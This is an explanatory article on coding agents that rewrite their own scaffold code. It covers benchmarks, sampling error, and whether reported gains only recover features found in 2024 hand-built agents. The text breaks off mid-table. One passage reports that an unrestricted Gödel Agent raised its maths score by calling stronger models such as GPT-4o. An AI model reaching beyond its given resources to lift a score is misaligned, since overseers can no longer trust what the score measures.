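# Bare starting agents in studies of coding agents that modify their own code

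## Coding agents, their scaffolds and how self-modification is tested

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software. Given a task, such as a bug report, it searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it has a solution to submit. Several research groups have had such agents modify their own source code to see whether an agent can improve its own coding ability. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a deliberately simple agent and reported that 80 rounds of changes raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing, from 20% to 50%. The meaning of such a gain depends on which part of the agent changed and how the test works.

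### The model and its scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that writes the prompts, carries out the actions the model requests and passes back the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the model and scaffold together an "agent". Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, count prompts, memory, tools and control logic as parts of the scaffold, and note that many engineers now call it a harness. A tool is a function that the model can call by name. For example, a shell tool runs a command on the computer and returns the output.

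Most scaffolds work as a loop. The scaffold sends the conversation to the model, the model replies with a tool call, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits its work or exhausts its budget. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on a simple loop like this. Of the 13, every agent that lets the model choose its own steps could read, search, edit and run code.

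The scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call, so token use grows with the square of the number of calls, as Epoch AI points out in *SWE-bench Verified*. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) Any long text that enters the conversation early therefore adds tokens to every later call.

### One bug fix, step by step

One small SWE-bench task is to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's username checks wrongly accept a name that ends in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human fix, which an agent could reach as follows.

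The scaffold puts the text of the issue and the location of the code in the prompt. The model replies with a shell command that searches the project for "UsernameValidator", which turns up in a file called `validators.py`. The model opens that file and finds the pattern that user names must match, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The bug is that in Python the dollar sign matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end of a text, so the pattern accepts a user name that ends in a line break. A careful agent will now write a short script that submits such a name, and run it to confirm the bug. The model then replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It reruns its script, runs the project's existing tests and submits. The scaffold collects the difference between the old and the new code as a patch.

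Anthropic published a log of Claude 3.5 Sonnet working through a task in much the same order. The model looked over the project, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the code and reran the script. This took 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100, and some runs stopped only when the model had filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

### Overwriting a file or replacing a passage

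Scaffolds differ in how the model edits a file. With the crudest tool, the model overwrites the file, so it must output the complete new content. Changing three lines in a 1,000-line file with about ten tokens per line would therefore take about 10,000 tokens of output. With a string-replacement edit, the model outputs one exact passage from the file and its replacement.

| | Overwriting the file | String replacement |
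|---|---|---|
| Lines the model must output | 1,000 | 6 to 10 |
| Approximate tokens | 10,000 | 60 to 100 |
| Typical failure | The model drops or alters a line it should have copied | The old passage matches nowhere, or in several places |

The six lines are the three old ones and the three new ones. The count rises to ten if the model has to add two neighbouring lines to each passage to make the location unique. Anthropic's agent had a context limit of 200,000 tokens, which twenty overwrites of this file would fill. Real fixes are seldom large enough to justify overwriting a whole file. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the human fixes in its sample of SWE-bench tasks changed about 17 lines on average.

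Anthropic tried several editing methods and found string replacement the most reliable, but it can still fail. Its tool makes an edit only if the old passage occurs exactly once, and otherwise returns an error. In the Django file, the faulty line appears word for word in two validators, so an agent that submits only that line will get an error and must add the class name above it. A single wrong space also makes an edit fail. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that calls to this kind of tool succeeded 93.4% of the time with GPT-5, but only 76% to 82% of the time with three other models. When separate helper models handled viewing and editing, edit success with those three rose by 13 to 18 points, but the share of solved tasks rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 points. Most failed edits therefore seem to lead to a retry rather than a failed task. However, the experiment compared two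 workable tools and does not measure the effect of switching from overwriting files to string replacement.

The value of that step should depend on file length. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained small models to answer in different edit formats and tested them mostly on short functions. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 57.1% of the exercises when it rewrote all the code and 54.4% when it located each change by the surrounding text. Rewriting therefore did not reduce accuracy, but its output grew in proportion to the length of the code. An agent that can only overwrite files should therefore be at a greater disadvantage in large projects than in short exercises. Developers of everyday tools have largely reached the same conclusion. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, Claude Code and Mistral Vibe used exact string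 replacement in July 2026, and Gemini CLI tried an exact match before falling back on looser ones.

### The self-modification loop

There are two ways to improve an agent, as Ren and colleagues set out: one can train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or one can change the scaffold. The systems at issue here do the second. The model is frozen, and its weights are the same at the end of a run as at the beginning. The scaffold, on the other hand, is a folder of ordinary code, and an agent that can repair Django can in principle edit that folder too. The procedure runs roughly like this:

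1. An outer program picks an agent to modify. At first there is only one, the starting agent or seed.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, failures included, and proposes a change, for instance a better search tool.
3. The agent receives this proposal in the form of a task and writes the change into a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program runs the new version on benchmark tasks and records the score.
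5. It keeps or drops the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Systems differ in which versions they keep and build on. A hill-climbing system builds only on the best version so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every version that still runs and can still edit code. When it picks a version to build on, it favors those with high scores and few descendants, so a weak version can still become the ancestor of a strong one. The evolved agent is the version reported as the best of a run.

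Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can modify their own code but not the outer program, which people wrote and which includes the archive and the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues state that the design assumes an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself. Both tasks involve editing code, but a benchmark score measures how well an agent fixes bugs that somebody has described, not how well it decides what its own scaffold lacks.

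### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a reported issue that a developer later fixed and supplied tests for. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests, those that the human fix caused to pass and those that passed both before and after it. The agent sees neither set, and the task counts as unsolved if any test fails. Because some of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. This review led to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in 2024.

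Code can pass the tests without being good. METR asked four maintainers to review patches to their projects that the automatic grader had accepted, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

A score on this benchmark also depends on both the model and the scaffold, and comparisons often fail to separate their contributions. Rombaut finds this problem in earlier studies of agent behaviour. The SWE-bench maintainers address it by running every model in the same minimal shell-only scaffold. Self-modification studies can instead keep the model fixed while the scaffold changes. Any difference in score between the starting agent and the evolved agent then comes from the scaffold or from chance.

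Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding agent Aider, also created Polyglot. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 difficult exercises from the teaching website Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Each exercise mostly involves work on a single file, and unit tests check the solution. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails gets a second attempt after seeing the test errors. Zhang and colleagues instead report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves with one submitted answer and without seeing the grading tests. The agent may write and run its own tests before submitting. Leaderboard scores include tasks solved on the second attempt, so they are not directly comparable with pass@1 scores.

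### Small task sets and sampling error

Few self-modification studies can afford to run every version on every task. A full run of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 cost Zhang, Pei and colleagues about $200, and if a search produces 80 new agents, scoring them all in full would take 40,000 task attempts. Researchers therefore score most versions on 50 to 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave each new agent 10 SWE-bench tasks to check that it could still edit code, then 50 more. An agent was tested on another 140 only if it solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. Even with this staged testing, a run took about two weeks.

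Scoring an agent on a sample of tasks introduces sampling error. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and it attempts *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of measured scores would fall within the range shown in brackets.

| Tasks | True rate 20% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±5.7 points (9–31%) | ±7.1 points (36–64%) |
| 60 | ±5.2 points (10–30%) | ±6.5 points (37–63%) |
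| 200 | ±2.8 points (14–26%) | ±3.5 points (43–57%) |

A rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be luck if both scores come from 200 tasks, since the standard error of the difference is only about 4.5 points. Individual steps are another matter. If one change lifts the score from 40% to 50% on 60 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, and the change may have done nothing at all. (The calculation treats the two runs as independent; the use of the same tasks for both narrows the error somewhat.)

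Selection adds to the problem because a study reports the best of many noisy scores. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 40% and their results were independent, the luckiest would score about 55% on 60 tasks. The real effect is smaller because all the agents face the same tasks. Retesting the leaders on 200 tasks reduces it further, but some of it remains if the 200 include the 60 on which the leaders were lucky.

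### A worn-out benchmark and an open question

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the newest models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 82 of them (59.4%), reviewers found flaws that made a pass extremely difficult or impossible, such as tests that demand a function name the issue never mentions. That April, Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, put the top score at 93.9% in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI's explanation is that models had seen tasks and solutions in training. It found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the issue, for certain tasks. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench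 Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

These defects matter less for scores between 20% and 50%, which are well below the ceiling. Two agents that share a frozen model also share whatever it has memorized, so memorization alone cannot produce a gap between their scores. However, a better editing tool might let an agent successfully apply a memorized fix.

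A gain of this size can therefore be genuine and still have two different explanations. The system may have found a technique that human designers had not used, or it may have added something ordinary that the starting agent lacked, such as a string-replacement edit. The second explanation is a serious possibility if the run starts from a bare agent, which has only a short prompt and a shell, sometimes with a simple file editor. The natural comparison is with hand-built agents of the same period, whose scaffolds people designed and tuned. Adding features that those agents already had is recovery, while finding a new technique is discovery, and a single run may well include both.

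## Why experimenters start from a bare agent

Most experimenters explain their choice of starting agent in a sentence or two. Zhang and colleagues call the first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine "intentionally lightweight", a simple starting point from which self-improvement "can be clearly demonstrated". They do not say why a simple start makes the demonstration clearer. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends that system so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications. The researchers again kept the first agent simple, this time to leave a broad search space and avoid restricting improvements too early. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts with a single Python file of 49 lines. Xu's aim was to put in as little human design as possible, so that the features of the scaffold emerge from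 the model's own experience.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) call putting a basic coding agent into a self-improvement loop "the natural approach". In the main text, they describe their own starting agent as sophisticated, a choice they made because they wanted practically useful results. In a figure caption, they describe it as the minimal code needed to begin. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agent had helper agents and an automatic overseer but could change a file only by overwriting it.

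Reducing human design is therefore one stated reason for starting from a bare agent. Other studies cite a short program or a common starting point. Leaving room for the score to rise and making it clear who wrote the code are two further reasons, but readers have to infer them from the phrase about a clear demonstration.

### Room for the score to rise

Detecting a large gain takes fewer tasks than detecting a small one. Suppose two agents each attempt *n* tasks, with independent results, and both solve roughly half. A gain *g* is then twice its standard error when *n* is about 2/*g*². A gain of 30 points needs about 22 tasks per agent, while a gain of 5 points needs about 800, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. With 200 tasks per agent, the smallest gain that reaches two standard errors is about 10 points, so an experimenter who started from a strong agent could easily miss a real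 but smaller improvement.

There may also be little left to improve. When Robeyns and colleagues ran their system on mathematics and science questions that one of its models already answered well on its own, the scores hardly rose.

A big rise from a low start shows that the loop can find improvements while easy ones remain, but it is much weaker evidence that the loop would find harder ones. Some of the rise may also come from extra computation instead of a better design, since an agent that makes several attempts and submits the best one will usually score higher. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the two effects by giving the starting agent the same computing budget as the evolved agent. If a starting agent scored 20%, rose to 30% with the larger budget and evolved into an agent that scored 50%, the method would attribute 10 points to computation and 20 to the new scaffold.

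### Who wrote which feature

Long before language models, it was already hard to tell how much a self-modifying program had achieved by itself. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

A bare start removes much of this doubt. If the first agent has no search tool and the last one does, the tool came from the run. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has only a short prompt, a shell and empty slots for memory and workflow rules, so anything in those slots at the end came from the run.

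An agent can write a feature without having come up with the idea for it. The model has probably seen descriptions of coding agents in its training data, and may write a string-replacement tool from memory. Xu blocked internet access during self-modification, except for a few sites such as package registries, but the model could still use what it had learned in training.

There is some evidence that models can arrive at designs they have not read about. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 improve a short program whose job was to improve other programs. The training data of their GPT-4 version ended in 2021, yet it proposed scaffold designs that researchers published only later. By the time of the experiment, though, most of these designs had been published, and other proposals, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, were old optimization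 methods applied to a new task. Starting from a bare agent does not let experimenters tell whether a model remembered a design or reinvented it.

### A program the model can read whole

The starting program of the Self-Taught Optimizer prompts a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues chose such a basic program to encourage creative proposals, keep the prompt simple and save tokens. A simple prompt matters because the program eventually has to improve itself. It then sends the model a prompt containing its own code, which also contains the text of a prompt, and this nesting would be hard to follow if the starting program were complicated.

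A coding agent faces less of this problem because it can open its files one at a time. A small codebase still helps, especially if the agent has crude tools. An agent that can only overwrite files needs about 500 tokens to rewrite a 49-line scaffold, a twentieth of what a 1,000-line file takes. This advantage is an inference, since the studies of coding agents do not give it as a reason for starting from a bare agent.

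An agent that modifies its own code can get worse even when it starts from a small program. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that modifies its own code while it is running. It initially solved tasks with chain-of-thought, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, which they chose because it is simple and versatile. In 100 trials on a mathematics benchmark, the score fell temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse agent than the initial one. The Self-Taught Optimizer improved with GPT-4 but got worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

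The advantage also shrinks as a run proceeds. In one of Xu's runs, the scaffold grew from 49 lines to 430 in five rounds. Yin and colleagues warn that an agent may eventually become too complex to understand itself. So success with a few hundred lines is limited evidence about large scaffolds that engineers have extended for years.

### Less human design to inherit

The goal of doing without human effort predates coding agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which gave several of these systems their name, describes a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is useful. The program aims to eliminate the need for human effort "in the most general way possible". Xu's starting agent follows the same idea. It has no limit on the length of command output, no timeouts, no way to shorten a long conversation and no error recovery, and the run is meant to show whether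 the agent needs them.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, started from human designs instead of a bare agent. In their system, a fixed "meta agent" writes other agents in code and stores them in an archive. The archive begins with published human designs, including chain-of-thought, methods in which the model criticizes and revises its answer, and debates between several copies of a model. They argue that building on human work is more efficient than starting from nothing, and they tested this by rerunning the search with an empty archive. The agents all used GPT-3.5.

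| Test | Best human design | Search from an empty archive | Search from human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| Multilingual mathematics (%) | 39.0 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects (%) | 65.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.6 |

Human designs clearly helped in reading comprehension. In mathematics the empty archive did better by 14 points, and Hu and colleagues suspect that its search explored more varied reasoning strategies. If so, this supports the worry in *Hyperagents* about restricting improvements too early. The last two rows differ by less than the margin of error. That margin covers only the choice of test questions, and another search from the same start might have produced a different result.

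Even the empty archive came with some human design. The meta agent worked inside a framework of under 100 lines, with ready-made functions for calling models and formatting prompts. Yin and colleagues also gave Gödel Agent an error handler and a step for thinking before acting, in addition to the means to read and change its own code. It scored 64.2% in mathematics with all its tools, 49.4% without the error handler and 50.8% without the thinking step.

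Human choices can also shape parts of the system outside the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that the original Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn benchmark logs into instructions for the next change. A simple starting agent can also be carefully designed. Zelikman and colleagues tried several starting prompts and kept the one that led GPT-4 to the most novel proposals.

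### The same start for every run

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) describes self-modification as a tree that grows from one fixed initial agent. A search method decides which agent in the tree to modify or test next, and its quality is the expected score of the agent it finally selects. Suppose two methods start from an agent with score *S* and end with agents that score *A* and *B*. The difference between their gains is (*A* − *S*) − (*B* − *S*) = *A* − *B*, so a low starting score does not automatically exaggerate one method's lead over the other. The starting score can still affect which method wins, because a method that quickly finds obvious repairs may not be good at refining a strong agent.

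Yang and colleagues used a common starting agent for another purpose, which was to learn why finished scaffolds differed. They ran the same procedure in eight programming languages with three models. All 24 combinations began with the same agent, so differences in the starting agent could not explain differences in the finished scaffolds. They also tested mini-SWE-agent, a small hand-built scaffold, within the same budgets. This comparison is valuable because a common start alone cannot show how the finished scaffolds compare with human-designed ones.

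Comparisons like these need the same starting agent, but it doesn't have to be bare. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), for example, begins every run with a scaffold that already has a record of the task's state, a check before the agent exits and a checkpoint halfway through.

### Repairs that look like discoveries

The main objection to a bare start is that it makes ordinary repairs look like discoveries. If experimenters leave out string-replacement editing, anyone familiar with coding agents could identify what is missing. When the agent adds the tool, it gains a new feature and scores higher, just as it would after a real invention.

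Gödel Agent's results in mathematics illustrate the difficulty. The agent started from chain-of-thought, which scored 28.0% with GPT-3.5, and reached 64.2% with the same model. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5, a published human design, scored 39.0%. The first 11 points of the 36.2-point gain therefore only brought the agent level with a known method, while the other 25.2 took it past every human design in the comparison. The total doesn't show this split. In a version without restrictions, the agent scored 90.6%, mainly because it had begun to ask stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, one run failed six times to improve its use of the language model, then sensibly replaced the model with a search algorithm, a textbook solution to such puzzles, and solved every one.

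The best reply is that a familiar weakness is enough to test whether a program can find and fix flaws in its own code. It may even be preferable, because the experimenters know what a good repair looks like. Yin and colleagues defend their work this way. They describe their experiments as a demonstration that recursive self-improvement is feasible, and they did not compare Gödel Agent with the most complex hand-built systems, which had taken researchers months or years to develop.

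This reasoning supports the limited claim that an agent with a frozen model can use its own test results to write changes that raise its score. It also supports comparisons between methods that begin with the same agent. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the unimproved first agent made all the changes, and the full system did better. Recovery can also have practical value if it saves engineers enough work to justify the cost of the run.

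Even given this reply, the size of a gain does not measure inventiveness, because the experimenters decided how much to leave out of the starting agent. The reply also does not support claims that a system matches or surpasses human designs. *Gödel Agent* says in its abstract that its system surpasses manually crafted agents, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that theirs performs on par with openly available ones. Such claims need a direct comparison with strong hand-built agents that use the same model on the same tasks. Forecasts of continued or accelerating improvement need evidence that gains continue after the agent has made the familiar repairs.

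Starting from a bare agent does least to support claims of novelty. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, says in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that open-ended exploration helps the system "discover truly novel solutions". Some of the changes may be novel, but a higher score cannot show that they are. Researchers would have to compare each change with the features that hand-built coding agents already had at the time.

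## What hand-built coding agents already contained

A feature of an evolved agent counts as known only if someone had published it before the run began. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both date from 2025, so the most relevant earlier agents are those from 2024. Even if the model reinvented a published feature, the gain still counts as recovery, because an engineer could have copied it from an existing agent.

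### SWE-agent and its special commands

SWE-agent, from May 2024, was one of the first agents for work on whole software projects. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled in an ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gives no warning when an edit is invalid, so they added a small set of commands designed for a language model instead of a human user.

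The search commands look for file names or for text inside files. If a search has more than 50 matches, the scaffold returns a message to narrow the search instead of listing them. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, and the model can scroll or jump to a line. The edit command takes a range of line numbers, replaces those lines and displays the result. The scaffold checks each edit with a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. If the linter reports a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model the error with an instruction to try again. The scaffold also shortens the conversation by reducing all but the last five command outputs to one line each. The prompt includes a demonstration of how to use the commands.

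With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and reran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. *SWE-agent* gives these scores, all with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version of the agent | Solved | Difference from full agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 18.0% | |
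| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer with 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer with the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Full history | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| Shell only, with demonstration | 11.0% | −7.0 |
| Shell only, no demonstration | 7.3% | −10.7 |

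The standard error of a difference between two of these scores is about 3 points if the runs are independent. The losses from removing the edit command or the whole interface are therefore hard to attribute to chance. The syntax check, the shortened history, the search commands and the demonstration each changed the score by about one standard error or less, so the evidence for any one of them is weak.

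Without the edit command, GPT-4 Turbo had to overwrite whole files, as it would with the Darwin Gödel Machine's first editor, or use shell utilities such as `sed`. It still had the other special commands but scored no better than the shell-only agent with a demonstration, so most of the interface's benefit for this model seems to have depended on better editing.

A new tool can also make an agent perform worse. When the search command showed one match at a time, the model tended to go through every match and use up its budget. It solved fewer tasks than it did with no search commands, though the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance.

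The paper's introduction gives the full agent's advantage over a plain shell as 10.7 points, but this compares the full agent, which had a demonstration, with a shell-only agent that had none. The advantage is 7 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9 when neither does.

Editing remained difficult even with the special editor. The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of the runs on the full benchmark. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found that the model eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Lite, according to an automatic classification by GPT-4o.

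### Anthropic's two-tool agent

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on SWE-bench Verified in a much simpler scaffold. The scaffold used SWE-agent's framework but gave the model only a shell tool and an edit tool, because Anthropic wanted to leave as many decisions as possible to the model. The agent solved 49% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best earlier system.

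*OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog post that compares two agents, reprints the prompt. The prompt gives the issue, says the test files need no changes, and asks for minimal changes to the other files. It then suggests five steps: explore the project, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, rerun the script, and think about edge cases. An evolved agent that learns to reproduce a bug before fixing it has therefore rediscovered advice from a published prompt.

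The shell tool takes a single command as input. Its description includes advice such as avoiding commands with very long output and running slow ones in the background. It also includes a `sed` command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file, so the model has two ways to view part of a file.

The edit tool has five commands, which Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents:

| Command | Function |
|---|---|
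| `view` | Shows a file or lists a directory; the model can ask for a range of lines |
| `str_replace` | Replaces one exact passage, including spaces and indentation, with another |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line number, with 0 for the start of the file |
| `create` | Writes a new file |
| `undo_edit` | Reverts the last edit to a file |

The developers also designed the tool to prevent common mistakes. Models sometimes gave a wrong relative path after moving to another folder, so the tool accepts only absolute paths, which start from the root of the file system.

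Most of the 49% came from the model. Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in the same scaffold, the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% and Claude 3 Opus scored 22%. SWE-agent had scored 33.6%, apparently with the same previous version, so the general-purpose editor and SWE-agent's special commands did about equally well with that model.

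Anthropic also says that developers cannot change the format of the tool's inputs because it is "built into Claude's model". This suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to use this editor. If so, an agent that runs on Claude and writes itself a string-replacement tool may improve both because the tool is better than overwriting files and because Claude has already practiced with a similar one. We cannot tell from the agent's score how much each of these contributed.

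### OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1

OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents, and its main agent, CodeAct, works by running Python and shell commands. On 1 November, ten days after Anthropic released its edit tool, Neubig and Wang (2024) announced in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* that the agent had scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified. They listed three changes: the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tool calls in a structured format instead of plain text, and fixes that helped the agent move between folders.

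*OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* shows that the agent also reused Anthropic's task prompt and edit tool, including the tool's description and code. OpenHands added a short system message with an instruction to look for a file before assuming where it is. It also wrote its own description of the shell tool, with instructions for commands that time out or wait for input. The prompt mistakenly named a folder that did not exist, and the logs show the model searching for it.

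Both agents solved 205 of the 500 tasks. OpenHands alone solved another 60, and Anthropic's agent alone solved another 40. If the two were equally good, each of these 100 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a 60-40 split is two standard deviations from even, so the four-point lead is at the edge of what chance would produce. The post quotes a reply from Xingyao Wang of OpenHands, who said that even the same code on the same tasks usually gives different results each time. For a self-modification run with this model, the scores of 49% and 53% are best treated as two measurements of nearly the same design.

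### Several patches and a way to choose

Other work dropped the loop in which the model chooses its own steps. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed sequence: find the relevant code, write many candidate patches and choose one to submit. To find the code, the model first picks likely files and then sees only an outline of each, with the headers of its classes and functions. The model found the right classes and functions in 58.3% of tasks when it saw the outlines, compared with 53.7% when it saw the complete files, and using outlines cost about a seventh as much.

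For each issue, the model writes 40 patches as string-replacement edits, in a format that Xia and colleagues took from the coding agent Aider. The scaffold then narrows them down:

1. It runs the project's existing tests, leaving out those that the model expects a correct fix to change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest.
2. It runs a reproduction test, which the model has written from the text of the issue, and keeps the patches that pass. If none passes, it ignores this test.
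3. It removes differences in spacing and comments and submits the patch that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the results were as follows:

| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Most frequent patch | 77 (25.7%) |
| Existing tests, then most frequent patch | 81 (27.0%) |
| Existing tests, reproduction test, then most frequent patch | 96 (32.0%) |
| Perfect choice among the 40 patches | 126 (42.0%) |

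The reproduction tests produced most of the improvement, although many were faulty. The model wrote a test that detected the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed with the human fix applied. Always choosing a correct patch when one was available would have solved 30 more tasks than Agentless did, so better patch selection alone could add up to ten percentage points.

Xia and colleagues describe their contribution as a sensible combination of existing techniques, and credit an earlier agent, SpecRover, with using generated reproduction tests to select a patch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a general-purpose model, still checks patches with existing tests, reproduction tests and a majority vote.

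A self-modifying agent might fill a gap in Agentless. *PatchPilot* (February 2025) points out that Agentless cannot revise its patches if none of them passes the checks. Agents that work in a loop can, because the model sees the failed test and can edit the code again. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues cite an earlier method for retrying after a complete failed attempt, Reflexion (2023), in which a model writes down what went wrong and uses these notes in its next attempt. A retry mechanism would count as a discovery only if it did something that these methods did not.

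Together, such choices already made a difference of more than 15 percentage points between hand-built agents using the same model in 2024. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 23.2% of the tasks, AppMap Navie 26.2%, AutoCodeRover-v2 38.4% and Agentless 38.8%. Part of that difference may come from extra computation, since Agentless wrote 40 patches per task. Agentless still cost less than SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, at $0.70 per task against $2.53.

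### A shell and a stronger model

In 2025 the developers of SWE-agent returned to a plain shell with mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python. The shell is the model's only tool, with no special viewer, edit command or syntax check. The agent runs each command in a fresh process and keeps the full history, including every output, in the conversation. The project page, *mini-swe-agent*, reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. The developers say that much of what they built in 2024 is no longer necessary for a useful agent and recommend the small version as the default choice.

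This makes mini-SWE-agent both a hand-built agent and a bare one. The "bash only" comparison on the SWE-bench website uses it as the shared scaffold for all models (Bash is the standard Linux shell). The SWE-bench maintainers do not tune the scaffold for higher scores, but they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 reads commands from the model's text and version 2 uses structured tool calls.

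Vals AI, a company that tests language models, uses the same scaffold. In its results of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell, probably with some help from memorized fixes. Vals AI tested two models both in mini-SWE-agent and in commercial scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffold | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
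| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The commercial scaffolds did not raise the score of either model. However, Claude Code and Codex cost much less and took about a quarter of the time, so the model may have done less work on each task. The table does not show which scaffold would score higher with equal effort. These models no longer need special tools to score above 80%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo with only a shell solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite at best. Weaker models still do badly in a plain shell. Command A solved only 7.8% in the same tests.

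The setup around a model still matters. Epoch AI reported that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. It made these changes together, so how much of the improvement came from the scaffold is unknown. Epoch AI still gives models an Anthropic-style editor as well as a shell.

The value of a feature therefore depends on the model. Removing an edit command lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by almost eight points, but might not lower a 2026 model's score at all. For later models, the 2024 ablations can only indicate which features were likely to matter.

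### Features known by the end of 2024

The table lists each feature with the earliest agent described above that had it, though some features may be older. The effects for SWE-agent come from tests with GPT-4 Turbo and those for Agentless from tests with GPT-4o, both on SWE-bench Lite.

| Feature | Hand-built agent | Date | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of part of a file | SWE-agent | May 2024 | 18.0%, against 12.7% with whole files |
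| Edit of a range of lines | SWE-agent | May 2024 | 18.0%, against 10.3% without an edit command |
| Syntax check on edits | SWE-agent | May 2024 | 18.0%, against 15.0% without it |
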